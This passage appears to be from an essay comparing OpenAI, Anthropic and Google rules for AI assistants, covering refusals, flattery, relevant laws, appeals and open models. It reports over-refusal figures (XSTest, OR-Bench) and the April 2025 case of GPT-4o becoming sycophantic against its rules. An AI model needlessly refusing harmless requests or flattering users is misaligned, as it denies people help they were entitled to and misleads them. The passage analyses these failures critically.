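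| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help hurting someone | Refuse if the plan is illegal or the content hateful. Avoid other abuse unless the user explicitly asks and no other rule forbids it | Treat clear ill intent as a reason to decline, even for an otherwise acceptable task | No threats, bullying or malicious attacks |
| A risky choice by an informed adult | Point out what the user may have overlooked, then leave the choice to the user | Lean toward the user's autonomy if the activity is legal and endangers nobody else | No help with dangerous activities, and no separate rule for informed adults |
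| Constant praise | Don't flatter by default | Don't flatter, and don't encourage reliance for its own sake | No specific rule |
| One-sided political content | Balanced by default, one-sided on request | Balanced by default, one-sided on request | Balanced by default, one-sided on request |

The companies agree most about politics. OpenAI's model will write an argument for limiting city buildings to three stories, or even for Stalin having been a good leader, although it should mention the millions of deaths. It won't write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS. OpenAI says its model is neutral by default because an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair.

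They differ more over cruelty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay asks for new ideas. The model should decline and offer to think of jokes that don't put anyone down. In another, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb he intends to build. The model should refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the plan, but it may do the same calculation for someone who mentions no such plan.

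It is less clear which rule covers the man with the grudge. OpenAI bans gratuitous abuse by default, but a user can lift the ban with an explicit instruction if no other rule forbids the result. This lets a balding professor ask for jokes about his hair. The man with the grudge could say that he gave an explicit instruction too, but that argument would probably fail because OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid harassment. Google's rule against bullying covers him more directly.

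*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists seven absolute limits that Anthropic sets for Claude, including help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and sexual material about children. None of them covers a single nasty email, which Anthropic leaves to Claude's judgment.

Mowshowitz sees this as a general difference between the companies. OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, while Anthropic tries to give Claude a good character and relies on its judgment. Rules are easier for outsiders to predict and check. Judgment may work better in a case nobody planned for, but the user can't look up the answer in advance. Rules also need good examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases.

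OpenAI also tells its model never to ask about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares innocent users from questions that a liar would get past anyway. But the rule seems too strict when a user asks for someone's new address, because the user's answer could point to a safer way to help.

On risky choices, OpenAI's 2026 revision comes close to the view that an assistant should inform people before overriding them. Mowshowitz quotes its warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made." Under this approach, the widower could keep his evenings of blackjack, and the saver would be told about the missing insurance and could then move her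 money.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on praise is less obvious. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses the February 2025 version, in which the rule against sycophancy was a default that users could change. In the October 2025 version, the rule against lying was also a default that users could change, so a user could tell the model to lie to him and call his bad poem brilliant. Anthropic rules out even white lies, though it doesn't count role-play or persuasive essays as lying. Claude could play an adoring fan for the poet but shouldn't sincerely tell him the poem is good.

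OpenAI's approach gives users more control over their own conversations. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with so many people that lies which seem kind individually could damage trust in what AI systems tell us. Both positions are reasonable for users who know what they have asked for. The greater danger is an assistant that learns to flatter someone who never asked for it. OpenAI has a useful safeguard against this. In its own products, including ChatGPT, personalization may override only the lowest level of its rules, which mainly covers matters such as whether to swear. A history of high ratings for praise should not be enough to switch off the rule against sycophancy.

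### What the law now requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned two practices that are relevant to personal assistants. A company may not use AI to manipulate or deceive people in ways that seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also may not use AI to exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behavior and significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

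An assistant that pushed expensive loans on people it had identified as deep in debt could break the second rule. The bus driver's flattering briefings probably break neither rule, because significant harm would be hard to show. The law targets the worst ways a company can exploit a preference and lets companies decide how to handle the milder ones.

Several US states regulate chatbots that people use for companionship. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking with a person. California's law, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules and extra protections for children, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation of California's law can sue. That law covers chatbots that can meet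 someone's social needs and keep up a relationship across conversations, which might include a general-purpose assistant with a good memory.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning companies from offering AI therapy. The ban is closer to hard paternalism, since it applies to adults who know they would be talking to software and prefer that to waiting for or paying a human therapist. They can still tell a general assistant about their problems, so the law may mostly change what companies can advertise.

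A July 2025 presidential order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It allows partisan answers when the user asks for them, and it doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public.

Companies often restrict more than the law does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn that specifies "no white people." The model should write the ad without the exclusion, even though US courts have given people considerable freedom to choose whom they live with. If the user specifies "no parents" instead, the model should include it. Many people would draw the line in the same place, but no legislature voted on it and users can't challenge it in court.

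### Wrong refusals and wrong help

A company's AI assistant may refuse a request it should have served, or serve one it should have refused. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best single response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would help them do so little harm.

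The reasoning can be put in a formula. Let p be the share of senders who mean harm, H the harm a refusal prevents for each of them, and B the benefit each of the others loses. Refusing does more good than harm if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

This holds when p is greater than B / (B + H). Suppose people ask how to find out where someone has moved. If an honest user would gain 1 unit from the answer and a stalker would do 99 units of harm, the company should refuse when more than 1% of the senders are stalkers. For a sharp reply to a rude email, the benefit might be 1 and the harm 0.25, so the company should refuse only if more than 80% of the senders are malicious. The formula does not count a malicious user's enjoyment as a benefit, in line with Harsanyi's view.

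It treats a unit of harm as equal to a unit of lost benefit, whoever bears it. But a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase his request or complain. Wrong help often harms somebody else, such as a woman whose new address the user wanted. She doesn't know the conversation took place, and she never agreed to the assistant's terms. This is a good reason to count her loss more heavily when it would be serious.

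Wrong refusals affect some users more than others. A nurse may ask about fatal doses so she can avoid giving one, and a woman who has left a violent husband may ask how people track phones because she thinks he is tracking hers. Their questions resemble dangerous ones, so a cautious company's assistant will refuse them more often than ordinary questions. The company has reason to be cautious, since a newspaper may report that its assistant helped a stalker but will rarely report that it refused to help a nurse.

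Researchers call refusals of harmless requests *over-refusal*. In 2023, Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built a test called XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of these questions outright and partly refused another 22%. OR-Bench, a much larger test from 2024, found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that both refusal rates put the models in the same order.

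Newer models have made the trade-off less severe. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 0.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The figure isn't directly comparable with XSTest's, because Röttger and his colleagues wrote their questions to provoke mistakes. A low rate can still affect many people. If users send an assistant 10 million such requests a day and it wrongly refuses 0.1%, it refuses 10,000 harmless requests daily.

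*Claude’s Constitution* counts being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" as a real risk, so Anthropic doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe. Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has tried to reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers by training models to judge whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is acceptable. The model can then explain the general chemistry of fireworks and leave out the details that would help someone build a bomb. OpenAI reported that this made the model more helpful and reduced the severity of its remaining mistakes. The approach works best when the dangerous part of an answer can be separated from the useful part, which isn't possible when a user asks for someone's address.

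### Seeing the rules and challenging them

Anthropic argues in *Claude’s new constitution* that publishing its rules lets people tell intended behavior from mistakes, make informed choices and give useful feedback. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany had several criticisms of the document but considered its release a step in the right direction. He also observed that Anthropic addressed it first to Claude, whereas rules for digital products increasingly focus on users.

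AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the episode and tests for similar failures by having one model write prompts based on a company's rules and other models judge whether the answers comply. Across 16 models from six developers, it found differences in compliance of up to 20%. Because AI judges make mistakes, a low score is more useful for finding possible problems than for measuring exactly how often a model breaks its rules.

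Users may also not know which rules apply to them. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks for its opinion gets a firm answer against the policy and may not learn that the developer chose it. OpenAI generally allows this in other companies' apps but not when it would bias answers in ChatGPT. A better rule would require the app to disclose the slant, since users can't discount a bias they don't know about.

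Users can read the rules more easily than they can challenge a refusal. A user can supply missing facts, such as that the phone she wants to check for tracking software is her own, and the assistant should reconsider. But she can't argue it out of a rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a man makes a good case for why the model should write erotica for him and his wife, and the model would violate the rules by agreeing. This is sensible when the alternative is a limit that the most persuasive users can talk their way past, but it means that users can't appeal a bad rule within the conversation.

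Major companies let people appeal when they lose an account. EU law also lets people challenge a social media platform's removal of their posts. A refused request usually gets no comparable review. Having a person check every refusal would be impractical, but companies could review a random sample and publish the error rate. They could also offer human review to people who depend heavily on an assistant, such as the paralyzed man who uses one to shop and bank. At the least, an assistant should decline openly. Anthropic requires this of Claude and forbids it to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work.

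Nobody outside the companies has a formal say in changing the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses a hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape," but the company decides what to do with their suggestions. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of amending its constitution or who must approve a change. He accepts that it is too early to make amendments difficult. Even so, a company could announce important changes in advance and explain why it rejected the main objections.

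### Leaving for a more permissive model

Users who dislike a company's limits can leave. OpenAI relies on this when it gives developers wide freedom, expecting those with overly restrictive rules to be "less competitive in an open market." The risk of losing customers is a fairly good check on needless refusals, because customers are the people who suffer from them. It works badly against flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer assistants that flatter them. It also does nothing for third parties such as the former colleague, who can't protect herself by changing her own subscription.

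A determined user can also download an open model, which is available to anyone, and run it on their own computer. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2023 that this would make any system of tiers difficult to enforce, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could host a model without its supplier's restrictions. Some people therefore conclude that refusing is pointless.

They overlook that easy switching weakens the case for refusing only if malicious users switch more readily than honest ones. In the earlier example of a request for where someone has moved, the benefit was 1, the harm 99 and the threshold 1%. If nine in ten stalkers would get the answer from another model, a refusal prevents only a tenth as much harm, or 9.9 units, and the formula raises the threshold to about 9%. But if nine in ten honest users would also find it elsewhere, a refusal denies them only a tenth as much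 benefit, and the threshold falls back to 1%.

They may well do so, since a stalker has a strong motive and the old friend who wants to send a birthday card may give up. But many harmful requests come from people who are angry for an evening and won't bother to install new software. The man with the grudge might be one of them. If he does find a model that will write his message, his email provider can still close his account, and if the message contains a threat, the police can deal with it without knowing which model he used.
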